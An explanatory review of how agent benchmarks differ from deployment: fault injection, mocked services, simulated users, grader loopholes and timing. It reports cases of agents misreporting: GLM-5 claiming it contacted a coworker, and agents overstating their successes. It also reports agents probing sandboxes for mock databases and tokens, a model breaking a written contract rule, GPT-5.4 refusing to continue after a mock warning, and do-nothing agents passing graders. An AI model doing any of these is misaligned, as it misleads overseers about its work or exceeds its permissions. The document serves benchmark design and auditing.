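
### Sites that never fail

Cloned sites also leave out many difficulties of the live web. Pages load reliably, logins persist, no cookie banners cover buttons, and nobody else changes the content. These omissions make tasks easier to complete legitimately, but they don't give an agent a way to fake a result.

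In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) measured the effect by putting a proxy between the agent's browser and the website. The proxy decrypts each response and either passes it on unchanged or replaces it with a fault. To simulate a network error, it waits 10 seconds and returns an error page. To simulate a server error, it returns the code a website sends when its own software fails. It can also delay the scripts that make buttons work, or add a pop-up. A rule sets which pages the proxy disturbs and how often. The agent and the benchmark need no changes, so the same tasks can run with and without faults.

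All three agents in the main experiment used GPT-4o. Kara and colleagues ran SteP, an agent that breaks a task into smaller routines, on 660 WebArena tasks, leaving out those that used the map. They ran REAL (112 tasks on replicas of popular sites) and WebVoyager (643 tasks on 15 live sites) with the agent that comes with each. In a further set of runs, the prompt included an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

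| Benchmark | No faults (%) | Network errors (%) | Network errors, told to refresh (%) | Server errors (%) | Server errors, told to refresh (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

On WebArena, network errors reduced the agent's successes by about 70%, mainly because it gave up. It took 12.6 steps per task without faults but only 3.2 with network errors, and often reported at once that the task was infeasible. The instruction to refresh doubled the number of steps and recovered a little under half of the lost successes. On WebVoyager, the same instruction restored almost the whole score, so the agent there could cope with the fault but did not try until it was told to. On REAL, the change from 4.5% to 3.6% is a difference of one task.

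These figures are weak evidence about agents of late 2026, because GPT-4o is several generations old and newer agents may refresh a page without being told. They also do not show how much an agent's performance would drop in deployment, where most pages load normally.

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They generated 10 websites with 149 tasks and ran eight models on a clean version and six disturbed ones. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, so it is not comparable with the WAREX success rates.

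| Version of the site | What changes | Average checkpoints passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54 |
| Noisy page code | Hidden decoys and broken-up text | 50 |
| Disordered layout | Rotated, resized and shifted elements | 46 |
| Failing actions | Clicks and typing fail 35% of the time | 46 |
| Pop-ups | Windows with varying messages interrupt the task | 43 |
| Double clicks, announced | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page explains this | 31 |
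| Double clicks, unannounced | Some buttons need two clicks, without explanation | 26 |

Human testers completed everything in every version. The models lost about a fifth of their checkpoints to pop-ups and about half to the unannounced double clicks. These models adapted badly to the unfamiliar double-click rule, but few real sites have such a rule, so pop-ups and failed actions matter more for predicting performance in deployment. The disturbances also made the models worse at judging their own work. In the worst case, they reported 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

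The two studies differ on pop-ups. Kara and colleagues found that agents usually dealt correctly with harmless pop-ups that had a close button. In the other study, the GPT-4o agent clicked to accept a pop-up's offer of free bitcoin in 109 of the 112 REAL tasks. The content of a pop-up can evidently matter more than its presence, so a builder who tests only a harmless banner will not learn how an agent handles a harmful one.

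Neither study isolates consent dialogs or login challenges. Like the CAPTCHA in AssistantBench, a login challenge can end a task altogether, and an agent may not be allowed to solve one. Changes in content are easier to add. *OSWorld 2.0* sends the agent new emails and chat messages during a task, some of which change what it has to do, and lists missed messages among the main causes of failure. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original OSWorld. Most of that difference probably has causes other than the messages, since the newer tasks take people a median of 1.6 hours and the original ones about two minutes.

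### When a fixed site becomes a shortcut

If a clean site also never changes, an agent could pass a task without reading the site. WebArena's shop has had the same menus and orders since 2023. A model whose training data included solutions might have memorized which links to follow, or even which product sold best in January.

Developers already openly tune agents to these sites. In its WebArena runs, Surfer 2 used a short extra prompt for each category of site, an approach its report traces to OpenAI. The score then also reflects the developer's knowledge of the sites, although such a prompt may contain only what an employer would tell a new employee.

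To test how much knowing the procedure helps, Gan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 written guides based on earlier procedures, such as "open Reports, then Bestsellers, set the period to months and enter these dates". With up to 25 actions, corrected successes rose from 57 to 63 of 165 tasks. The agent solved 20 tasks only with the guides and 14 only without them, so the net gain could easily be chance. But on the 20 tasks solved only with the guides, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9. Most of the gains were on sites with stable menus, and on the map tasks the guides did more harm than good.

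This evidence is indirect because the agent read the routes in its prompt. The experiment does not show that any agent replays a route it memorised in training, but it suggests that a memorised route would save steps more reliably than it would raise the score.

A remembered route can also be more useful than a remembered answer. A company whose staff use the same management system every day would want an agent to know the way to the sales report, so remembering the route is a legitimate shortcut. The route is useless if the agent is meant for sites it has never seen. A remembered answer is useless in both cases, because the best-selling product changes from month to month.

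A builder can tell whether an agent is reading the report or reciting a remembered answer by changing one thing at a time. If the orders in the shop change and the menus stay the same, an agent that gives the old answer is reciting. Changing the menus is a less conclusive test, because the models in *StressWeb* lost checkpoints when the layout became disordered, even though the sites were new and had no published route to remember.

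Gan and colleagues found at least one task in which the reset may have left changes from the previous run in place, and one guide that nearly gave away an intermediate answer. Either can make it look as if the agent remembered the solution.

### Repairs in WebArena-Verified

WebArena-Verified, a 2025 revision of WebArena, corrects reference answers and rewrites unclear tasks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified's two new graders. One checks the agent's reply, and the other checks the requests the browser sent to the site during the task. If the task is to write a forum post, the second grader looks for the request that creates the post, so an agent can no longer pass just because a page displays the right words.

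The new grading is also deterministic, according to *Web$hell* (2026), so the same run always gets the same verdict. Dong and colleagues recommend matching open answers by type and cite WebArena-Verified in support. Such a grader can recognise "63 minutes" and "1 hour 3 minutes" as the same duration and reject a list of a thousand numbers.

The stricter check can also reject legitimate work. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* presents Baya, an agent that can use a site's API instead of its pages. When Baya creates the requested post through the API, a user would see no difference, but the grader gives no credit because the expected browser request is missing. To compare Baya with ordinary browser agents, its developers kept the revised wording and corrected reference answers but returned to WebArena's older checks for many tasks. This restores credit for legitimate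 work but also brings back some of the older checks' looseness.

Checking the forum's own database would cover both routes, because the result would not depend on how the post got there. WorkArena checks its records in the same way. The agent could not fake a record without access to the database.

Better grading alone does not hide the answers or ensure that a copied site stays complete. The BenchJack study supplied the patches against the file address, moving the answers to a separate folder and blocking such addresses in the browser. The developers of Web$hell had to leave 23 of the 812 tasks out of their WebArena-Verified run because they could not download the copy of Wikipedia that those tasks needed.

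### Repairs in later versions of OSWorld

The OSWorld runs that Dong and colleagues audited came from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, so the eight rejected solutions and the missing battery are faults that remained after the revision.

OSWorld 2.0 replaces a single pass-or-fail result with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. It checks them all against the final state, in no fixed order, so agents can take different routes. A forged file is also less useful when it satisfies only one of many checkpoints. But partial credit can make an agent look more capable than it is. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit while finishing about a fifth of the tasks.

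The builders prefer checking files and records to relying on a model's judgment. Model judges account for 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of the score on any task. The builders test each judge's prompt on correct results and on similar-looking wrong ones before accepting it.

Each task also goes through three rounds of testing. A coding agent writes tests for the grader, two people independently complete the task, and several leading agents attempt it. The builders then look for cases where the grader gave credit although the requested work wasn't done, or denied credit for correct work. If they can list the acceptable results, they widen the check to include them; otherwise, they tighten the instructions or drop the task.

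Each dated release of OSWorld 2.0 bundles the tasks, the virtual machine and the cloned sites. LongHorizon-Harness names the release it used, 24 June 2026, so another team can repeat the test on the same version. It also states that its agent could use shell commands, while most of the official baselines only clicked and typed. Without that detail, a reader could mistake the advantage of shell access for greater skill at clicking and typing.

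## Tool-use sandboxes: mocked services and simulated users

Many agents work by calling tools that send requests directly to a service, such as an email account or a shop's order system, instead of opening pages and clicking buttons. They often talk to a customer at the same time. In the sandbox, a mock replaces the service and a language model plays the customer. The agent may then get credit for a task because the mock accepts a request that the real service would refuse, or because the simulated customer is easier to deal with than a real one.

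### Four ways to stand in for a service

The simplest mock gives a fixed reply. A mock refund tool, for example, answers "refund issued" to any order number the agent sends. It doesn't update the order, so a later lookup shows no refund. An agent that makes up an order number succeeds, while one that checks its work may conclude that the refund failed.

A coded mock is a small program with its own database. When the agent cancels an order, the program changes the record, and later lookups show the change. The mock enforces only the rules its builder wrote. If the builder left out a check on who owns an order, the agent can refund a stranger's purchase.

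A builder can also have a language model simulate the service and make up each reply. ToolEmu, a 2023 benchmark with 311 tools, works this way. This approach saves a lot of programming, but the model has to keep its replies consistent with what it has already made up. If the agent guesses an order number, the model may supply a plausible order to go with it.

The fourth option is to run the real application locally, as WebArena does with GitLab. This takes more resources, but the application comes with its own permissions, input checks and database. Anything outside the application is still missing, such as the bank that pays out a refund or the colleague who has to approve it.

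| Stand-in | Permissions | Input checks | Consistent state | Side effects | What an agent could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed replies | None | None | None | None | Succeeds with a made-up order number |
| Coded mock with a database | Only those the builder wrote | Only those the builder wrote | Usually good | Only those the builder wrote | Gets a refund that the real service would refuse |
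| Model that invents replies | Up to the model | May vary between calls | May contradict earlier replies | Described in words only | Gets a record for an order that does not exist |
| Real application run locally | Real, unless the agent has an administrator account | Real | Real | End at the edge of the sandbox | Skips an outside payment or approval |

Agents sometimes send invalid requests that a mock would accept if it didn't check its inputs. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on mocks of personal and workplace apps. One task was to schedule a meeting in Lark, a workplace app, with a colleague as host. The agent had her phone number, but the calendar tool needed her internal user ID, which another tool could look up. Weaker models often skipped the lookup and entered the phone number or an invented ID, which led to errors that a mock accepting any text in that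 field would have missed.

### One refund under two mocks

In an invented task, Maria bought headphones listed at $80 and a case listed at $20. A 10% discount applied to the whole order, so she paid $72 for the headphones. She has returned them and wants her money back.

The shop's refund service enforces three rules. The agent must verify Maria's email address before it can open her order, a refund can't exceed what she paid for the item, and the service refunds each item only once. The shop also has a written policy that agents should offer an exchange first, but the service can't enforce it.

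| What the agent does | Lax mock | Mock with the real rules |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the order without verifying Maria's address | Shows the order | Refuses |
| Requests a refund of $80 | Replies "refund issued" | Refuses, because Maria paid $72 |
| Repeats a successful request to be sure | Replies "refund issued" again | Refuses the second refund |
| Never offers an exchange | Does not react | Does not react |

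If the grader checks only whether the order is marked as refunded, the agent passes under the lax mock without verifying anyone or working out the right amount. The real service would have refused its first two requests, so the sandbox made this exploit possible.

Under the stricter mock, the agent can still recover by reading the error, verifying the address and requesting $72, in which case it has done the required work. But if the real service returns only "invalid amount", a mock that returns "the maximum is $72" reveals an amount the agent should have had to work out.

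The missing exchange offer is a different kind of fault, a carried-over exploit. The real service would let the refund through and Maria would be happy, but the shop would object. A mock that blocked the refund until the agent had offered an exchange would hide the problem from the shop. The mock should enforce only what the real service enforces, and the grader should check the remaining rules.

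*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe et al., 2026) includes several tasks built around rules that no service enforces. In one, a legal document prohibited amending any contracts until the clients had been notified, but the agent could still edit them. With the agent software OpenClaw, GLM-5 broke the rule in 10 of 15 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of 20. A mock service that locked the contracts would have hidden this difference between the models.

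### Checking a mock against the real service

A builder can't find missing rules by reading the mock's code, because the code contains only the rules that somebody thought of. Documentation often leaves out rules too. Wang and colleagues therefore derived their mocks from the behaviour of the real services.

People first wrote valid calls for each tool and recorded the real server's replies. A language model then altered these calls to make them fail, for example by leaving out a required field, exceeding a limit or combining contradictory settings. The team sent the faulty calls to the real server and recorded the errors. A second model discarded calls that had failed for unrelated reasons. A language model then used these records to write a Python program for each tool. Each program checks the input, updates the stored data and returns a reply.

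Wang and colleagues tested the mock by replaying 50 real interactions with Lark's 14 tools, half of which had succeeded and half failed. Before each replay, they reconstructed the data that the real service had held during the original interaction, so that a missing user or calendar could not cause a false mismatch. They compared the mock with one they had built from the documentation alone.

| Result of the replay | Mock built from recorded calls | Mock built from documentation |
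|---|---|---|
| Accepted calls that the real service accepted | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Refused calls that the real service refused | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Agreement overall | 94% | 58% |

The documentation-based mock accepted 8 of the 25 calls that the real service had refused, and an agent might use any of these as a shortcut. It also refused 13 of the 25 valid calls because it enforced constraints that the real service does not have. A poor mock can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is.

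The 94% result is encouraging, but it comes from only 50 interactions, fewer than four per tool, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%. The test also covers only one of the benchmark's 12 personal services. A builder who repeats it should replay calls that were not used to write the mock and include some long sequences, since an error in the stored data may not show until several calls later.

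Li and colleagues used a similar method for their mocks of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. They recorded 169 pairs of requests and replies from real accounts and wrote 328 automated tests that compare the mocks with these recordings. The tests check which fields a reply contains, what type of value each field holds, how an empty list is represented and what else changes after an edit.

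The team found 11 recurring kinds of bug this way and fixed them before testing any agents. The most common was a mock that returned the whole object after a change when the real service returns only a few fields. The extra fields can save the agent a lookup that it would need in deployment. Other mocks lacked items that every real account has, or stored a fixed value where the real service calculates a new one. For instance, a fixed count of unread messages would mislead an agent that uses the count to check its work.

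These tests mostly compare the form of replies, so a mock can pass them even if it lacks a rule that no recorded request triggered. The mocks also cover only part of some services (45 of Slack's 83 API methods, for example) and leave out rate limits, delays and other people working in the same account. Li and colleagues say they can't confirm whether simpler mocks would have produced different scores. Finding out would require running the same agents on both the simpler mocks and the existing ones.

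An agent can also find out that a service is mocked. The command-line tool for the Google mocks displayed a warning that authentication was disabled and that requests would not go to Google. With OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 runs across 21 tasks after seeing this warning, and wrote in one of them that it "shouldn't pretend to update anything". With Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, the same model continued despite the warning. The refusals lowered the model's score with OpenClaw, although the warning would not appear in deployment.

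### Keeping the agent out of the mock's data

A mock service written in code keeps its records in a database, often on the same machine where the agent runs commands. An agent that can open the database file could mark a refund as paid without calling the refund tool, or read the test data to find out which records matter. Users of a real service such as Gmail can't edit its database, so this kind of exploit exists only in the sandbox.

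Li and colleagues separated the agent's privileges from those of the mocks. The agent runs under a user account that can't open the folders with the databases and task files, and the usual program for reading such databases isn't installed. In one sequence, an agent listed the system's settings, found the addresses of the mocks and tried to open the calendar's database. The program was missing, so the agent tried again through Python, got a permission error and went back to the normal API.

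None of these attempts succeeded in 7,224 trials. The agents that tried usually went on to complete their tasks, and Li and colleagues describe the attempts as opportunistic. How often agents probed the system depended heavily on the agent software. When given no instructions for the tools, GPT-5.4 probed the system in 80% of runs with Codex but only 4% with OpenClaw.

Not all of this probing was improper, since an agent without instructions has to find the services somehow. In one run, GLM-5 found the mock Slack's address and an access token in the system's settings, then used them to list the channels and post messages. A real company might also leave a token in its settings, and an agent could use it the same way. Whether the user would object depends on what they had authorised. An auditor should therefore count calls to the mock's public API separately from attempts to open its database.

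### Logs kept by the service

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moved the mocked services out of the agent's sandbox, and the agent can reach them only through the tools for its task. Each mock records every request in full in its own log, which the harness clears between runs. Grading scripts and reference answers enter the sandbox only after the agent has stopped.

The log shows what the agent did even when the agent's own report is wrong. Li and colleagues saw GLM-5 fail to open a conversation with a coworker, post the message to Slack's built-in bot instead, and report that it had contacted him. A grader that read only the final report would have passed this step, but a log shows who received the message.

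Logging requests doesn't add the checks that a mock service lacks. If the mock accepts an $80 refund for Maria that the real service would have refused, the log records the request correctly, but the grader still needs a rule that compares the amount with what she paid. The builder also has to block the agent's access to the address where the harness reads and clears the log.

Code is better than a language model at applying such rules. Ye and colleagues gave a judge model the full trajectory and the grader's source code for more than 2,000 runs by five agents. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the coded rules had found. When it also received the service logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The number of violations is small, but the result suggests that adding evidence to a judge's prompt does not replace a programmed check. To detect an email to an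 unauthorised address, for example, a program only has to compare the recipient in the log with a list.

### Graders that accept too little

Even an accurate mock is of little use if the grader barely checks the result. FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of tasks from workplaces such as factories and warehouses, is an extreme case. The UC Berkeley team that built BenchJack found that FieldWorkArena's validator checked only whether the last message came from the agent and never compared the answer with the correct one. An agent could therefore pass by sending an empty message, which would be worthless as a safety report in deployment.

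τ-bench has a less obvious flaw. It is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's policy while it looks up and changes records. The grader compares the final database with the expected one and, where the customer asked for information, searches the agent's replies for the required text.

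In some tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the 2025 study that introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, reports that a do-nothing agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%).

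This can make a score very misleading. Suppose an agent passes 25 of the 50 airline tasks. If these include the 19 that need no action, it has completed only 6 of the other 31. A real customer would expect at least a refusal and a reason, so doing nothing is an exploit created by the sandbox. Declaring a task impossible without trying is different, because a real user might believe it.

τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, appeared in 2025 with 279 tasks in three domains. Researchers still use the original, and the new version does not correct the scores already published for it. A benchmark builder can deal with the flaw by requiring the agent to state the refusal, and by pairing each forbidden request with a similar one that the policy allows. An agent that refuses everything then fails the allowed request in each pair. Publishing the do-nothing agent's score beside the others also helps,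 because it shows how much an agent can score without acting.

The scale can start above zero even with a more detailed grader. Claw-Eval calculates its score as

score = s × (0.8c + 0.2r)

Here c is the share of the task completed, from 0 to 1, and r is the share of failing tools with which the agent later succeeded. The safety term s is 1 if the agent broke no safety rule and 0 otherwise, so a single forbidden email reduces the score to 0. When no tool fails, r is 1. The main experiments included no artificial tool failures, so by this formula an agent that completes nothing and breaks no rule still scores 0.2. That is far below the pass mark of 0.75, but it raises the average scores.

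Safety tests need particular care because an agent that does nothing causes no harm. In Li and colleagues' scoring, harmful actions can push the score below zero, inaction scores zero, and a safety task counts as safely completed only at 0.8 or more. Without instructions for the tools, six models running in OpenClaw took unsafe actions in at most 4% of safety trials, but they also safely completed at most 2%. With full instructions, unsafe actions rose to between 7% and 23%, and safe completions to between 26% and 50%. A grader that counted only harm would therefore have given the models better scores without instructions, when they could do very little.

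### Simulated users compared with people

A simulated user is a language model that talks to the agent, following instructions such as "exchange the keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches". Two studies from 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated user with people, who played the customer and talked to the same agent the simulated users had talked to.

| | Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* | Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation* |
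|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 165 shop and airline tasks | 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels |
| People | 451 in the US | Roughly 340 in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Simulated users | 31 models | GPT-4o in the main comparison |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% for US participants |
| Success with simulated users | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

The two studies' success rates with people are not comparable because the agents and tasks differ, but in each study the agent did better on average with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues found a gap of up to 14.2 points, well beyond what chance would explain with three human conversations per task, though this figure comes from the most favourable of 31 simulators. Most general-purpose models raised the agent's success rate when they simulated the user, but four models trained specially to imitate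 people lowered it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's success rate depends on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore report an improvement of almost nine percentage points by switching simulators, without changing the agent.

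An average can also hide errors in both directions. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of five runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times in a row will often do somewhat better when tested on it again.

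The gap also differed between groups. Among US participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50.0% is close to the first group's rate but overstates the second's by more than 10 points. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

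### Why simulated customers are easier

Simulated customers tend to provide too much information. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a person playing a customer returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, then had trouble identifying the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number and the refund method, and finished in three turns. In the invented refund task, a simulated customer might open with her email address, her order number and the $72 she paid, leaving the agent little to find out.

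Simulated users are also more cooperative than human ones. When the agent opened the wrong airline booking, the human user replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, while the simulated user apologised and suggested another booking to try. About 29% of human turns had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of turns simulated by GPT-4o. Seshadri and colleagues found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated turns and 19.9% of human ones.

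A simulated customer who is too easily satisfied raises the agent's score when the grader relies on the customer's opinion. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did on how human it seemed and on whether they would use it again, but was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. τ-bench's score does not depend on such ratings, so a satisfied customer can help the agent there only by how it behaves in the conversation.

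Participants' opinions do not match τ-bench's score well either. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had failed. Some of these may be grading errors, such as rejecting a valid solution that the builders had not foreseen. In others, the customer may not have known that the agent had changed the wrong record. An auditor needs both the customer's verdict and the database to tell these cases apart.

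Both studies compared simulated users with people playing customers, not with real customers. Some participants may have misread instructions about an order that was not theirs. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62.2% of a sample of 45 failed human conversations to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of a matching sample of simulated ones. People dealing with their own orders might make fewer such mistakes, so the studies may exaggerate the gap between simulated users and real customers. However, Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that a judge model rated as properly role-played, which may have removed some of the most difficult customers.

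### Whether agents exploit simulated users

In the terms used earlier, both studies show easier work rather than avoided work. The agent did less because the simulated customer was easier to deal with, and there is no sign that it chose its behaviour to exploit the simulation.

An agent might exploit a simulated customer by asking for the expected outcome, which may be in the simulator's instructions but which a real customer would not know. It might also talk the customer out of the difficult half of a request, or ask dozens of questions, which the simulator would keep answering after a real customer had lost patience. An agent trained against a simulator could learn such habits if they raised its reward.

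Claw-Eval offers indirect evidence on whether agents benefit from asking endless questions. In 38 of its tasks, a simulated client reveals important facts only when the agent asks, over at most eight rounds. Across 13 models, the average number of rounds had almost no correlation with how reliably the model passed (0.07). How well-aimed the questions were had a strong correlation (0.87), partly because question quality also counts towards the score. However, the eight-round limit leaves little room for an agent to benefit from persistence.

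A builder can test for this kind of exploit by adding a harmless fact that no customer would know, such as an internal record number, to the simulator's instructions. If the agent asks for the fact and then uses it, the builder will see this in both the trajectory and the service log. The builder can then remove the fact, run the same tasks again and see how many the agent still passes.

Prompting a simulated user to act more like a person does not reliably make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. When Seshadri and colleagues asked their simulator to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks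 moved to a different difficulty level. The match with human results improved for some groups and worsened for others.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and repeating a smaller set of tasks with real people, covering every domain and including easy and hard cases. The builder can then check whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators. If an agent leads only with simulated customers, the builder has no good reason to expect it to lead with real ones.

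## Missing time, cost and consequences

Mocked services usually respond immediately, and simulated customers rarely lose patience. In many sandboxes, the environment also pauses while the model thinks, calls are free, failed attempts have no consequences, and nobody notices or resists what the agent does. An agent can then pass the test with methods that would be too slow or too expensive in deployment, or would get it locked out.

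### Paused and running clocks

An environment with a paused clock freezes while the model generates its next action, instead of continuing to change as it would on a running clock. This matters whenever something in the task can change without the agent doing anything, such as a price or a colleague's plans.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, measure the delay in two ways:

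response latency = tʳ − tᵒ

action age = tᵃ − tᵒ

Here tᵒ is when the agent observes the environment, tʳ is when the model's response arrives, and tᵃ is when the action takes effect. The action age is longer than the response latency if the action has to wait after the response arrives, such as for the next step of a game.

One example comes from Snake, a game in which the player steers a snake that never stops. The snake moves one square every 667 milliseconds. At step 201 a left turn is safe, and the agent chooses it. But the response takes 824 milliseconds, so the snake moves another square down before the turn takes effect, then turns left at step 203 into a deadly obstacle. If the agent saw the board exactly at step 201, the turn took effect two steps, or about 1,333 milliseconds, later. If the game had paused while the agent responded, the same decision would have been correct.

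The same thing happens on ordinary screens. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, asked an agent to click a notification that disappears after 4 seconds. The agent picked the right spot every time but needed 5.3 seconds, so its success rate was 100% with the clock paused and 0% with it running. In *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026), none of five agent set-ups chose a wrong action under tight time limits, but some still failed.

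A faster model does not solve every timing problem. Chen and Wang point out that an agent can also miss a change completely, act on an old screenshot when a newer one is available, or send a correct action that becomes wrong before it arrives. In one of their tasks, a login code changed 2 seconds after it appeared. Typing the original code always failed. Running the model again on a new screenshot worked in 98 of 100 trials, and replacing the code just before typing worked in all 100. A test with a paused clock would have hidden this weakness in the agent's software.

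### Charging for tokens instead of seconds

A running clock makes a test harder to repeat, because response times depend on the provider's hardware and how busy it is. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 34 browser games, therefore pauses the game while the model responds, so that scores reflect the quality of decisions rather than their speed. It also has a version in which the game keeps running.

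Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, use a third kind of clock in their 50 web and game tasks. It charges simulated time for each token, the small unit of text that a model generates:

Δt = n / (B × f)

Here n is the number of tokens the model generates before it acts, f is the number of screenshots per simulated second, and B is the number of tokens that fit between two screenshots. The main settings are B = 64 and f = 1, so generating 64 tokens takes one simulated second.

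In a game of Gomoku (five in a row) with 10 seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash used 1,501 tokens on its first move. That took 12.52 seconds on the running clock, so the agent ran out of time. The token clock would have counted about 23.5 seconds (1,501 tokens at 64 per second), and the paused clock would have counted none.

The token clock gives the same delay for the same output on any hardware, but this also hides differences in speed that users would notice. Two models designed for live conversation ranked higher on the running clock than on the token clock, and Tang and colleagues suggest that fast serving may partly explain this. A builder who knows the deployment hardware can emulate its delay, but still has to check the emulation against that hardware.

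### What a running clock does to scores

In *AutoPILOT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of agent software on 120 browser games, using both kinds of clock. VISTA performs one action per call to the model. AutoPILOT also lets the model write a short program that monitors the screen and keeps playing without further calls. They also tested both kinds of software on GameWorld's 170 tasks.

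| Experiment | Agent | Paused clock | Running clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, high effort | 70.0 | 14.0 |
| Tang and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 70.0 | 24.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, own games | GPT-6.1 Sol with VISTA | 56.1 | 38.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues, own games | GPT-6.1 Sol with AutoPILOT | 73.1 | 68.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, GameWorld | GPT-6.1 Sol with VISTA | 84.1 | 42.9 |
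| Zhao and colleagues, GameWorld | GPT-6.1 Sol with AutoPILOT | 82.9 | 80.0 |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 43.9 | 1.5 |
| Pan and colleagues | Jev | 28.3 | 13.5 |

The last two rows give average progress on a scale from 0 to 100, and the others give success rates in percent.

Pausing a test while models respond can reverse their ranking. Jev is a model that picks from a list of choices in about half a second, while GPT-6.1 Sol takes about 19 seconds per response. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol did better than Jev in five of six game types when the games paused for each response, but scored only about a ninth as much as Jev when the games kept running.

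The effect depends on what happens while the agent is idle. To classify their games, Zhao and colleagues stopped all actions for 60 seconds and recorded whether the player came to harm, the world merely kept moving, or nothing happened. These are the success rates for GPT-6.1 Sol with VISTA:

| While the agent is idle | Paused clock (%) | Running clock (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The player comes to harm | 56.7 | 16.7 |
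| The world keeps moving harmlessly | 55.8 | 37.5 |
| Nothing happens | 55.8 | 60.8 |

A builder can apply the same check to the real setting. If an agent repairs code in a project that nobody else is changing, pausing the clock probably does little harm to the test.

The choice of clock can also change which settings look best. With Claude Opus 5, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased success from 62% to 70% on the paused clock in *Realtime-Bench* but reduced it from 44% to 30% on the token clock. More reasoning can still help on a running clock. With Claude Opus 5.5, it raised AutoPILOT's success from 53.3% to 69.2%, because a better program keeps acting well for many steps.

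Slow decisions cause the problem whether or not an agent uses a language model. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that rescue objects from simulated fires, floods and storms. When the simulation kept running while the agents decided, all seven language-model agents rescued less. So did a conventional search program that took about 4 seconds per decision, but a program with simple fixed rules did about as well as before.

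Agents can score poorly on timed tasks for reasons other than delay. In *GPTNT*, by Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026), two agents work together to defuse a simulated bomb, where one sees the bomb and the other sees the instructions. No model succeeded in real time, though nine out of ten human pairs did. But the models also struggled when given a single puzzle and unlimited time to think.

A running clock can also make a test unrealistic. On the web tasks in *Realtime-Bench*, people had unlimited time to read the instructions beforehand but succeeded in only 7.3% of attempts, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The participants were new to the tasks, but their low success rate suggests that the time limits are stricter than those of most office work.

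### Office tasks in Gaia2

Most of these results come from games, where a second can decide the outcome. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests timing in more ordinary work, on a simulated phone with 12 apps such as email, calendar and messaging. In one task, the agent has to message the colleagues the user is meeting and order a cab if no one replies after three minutes. The grader checks whether each important action falls within an allowed time window.

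New messages and other events arrive according to the simulation's own clock. The harness pauses the simulation while the model responds, then moves the clock forward by the time the response took. This preserves the delay but keeps provider outages and rate limits from spoiling the test. The score therefore omits the effect such outages would have on a real user.

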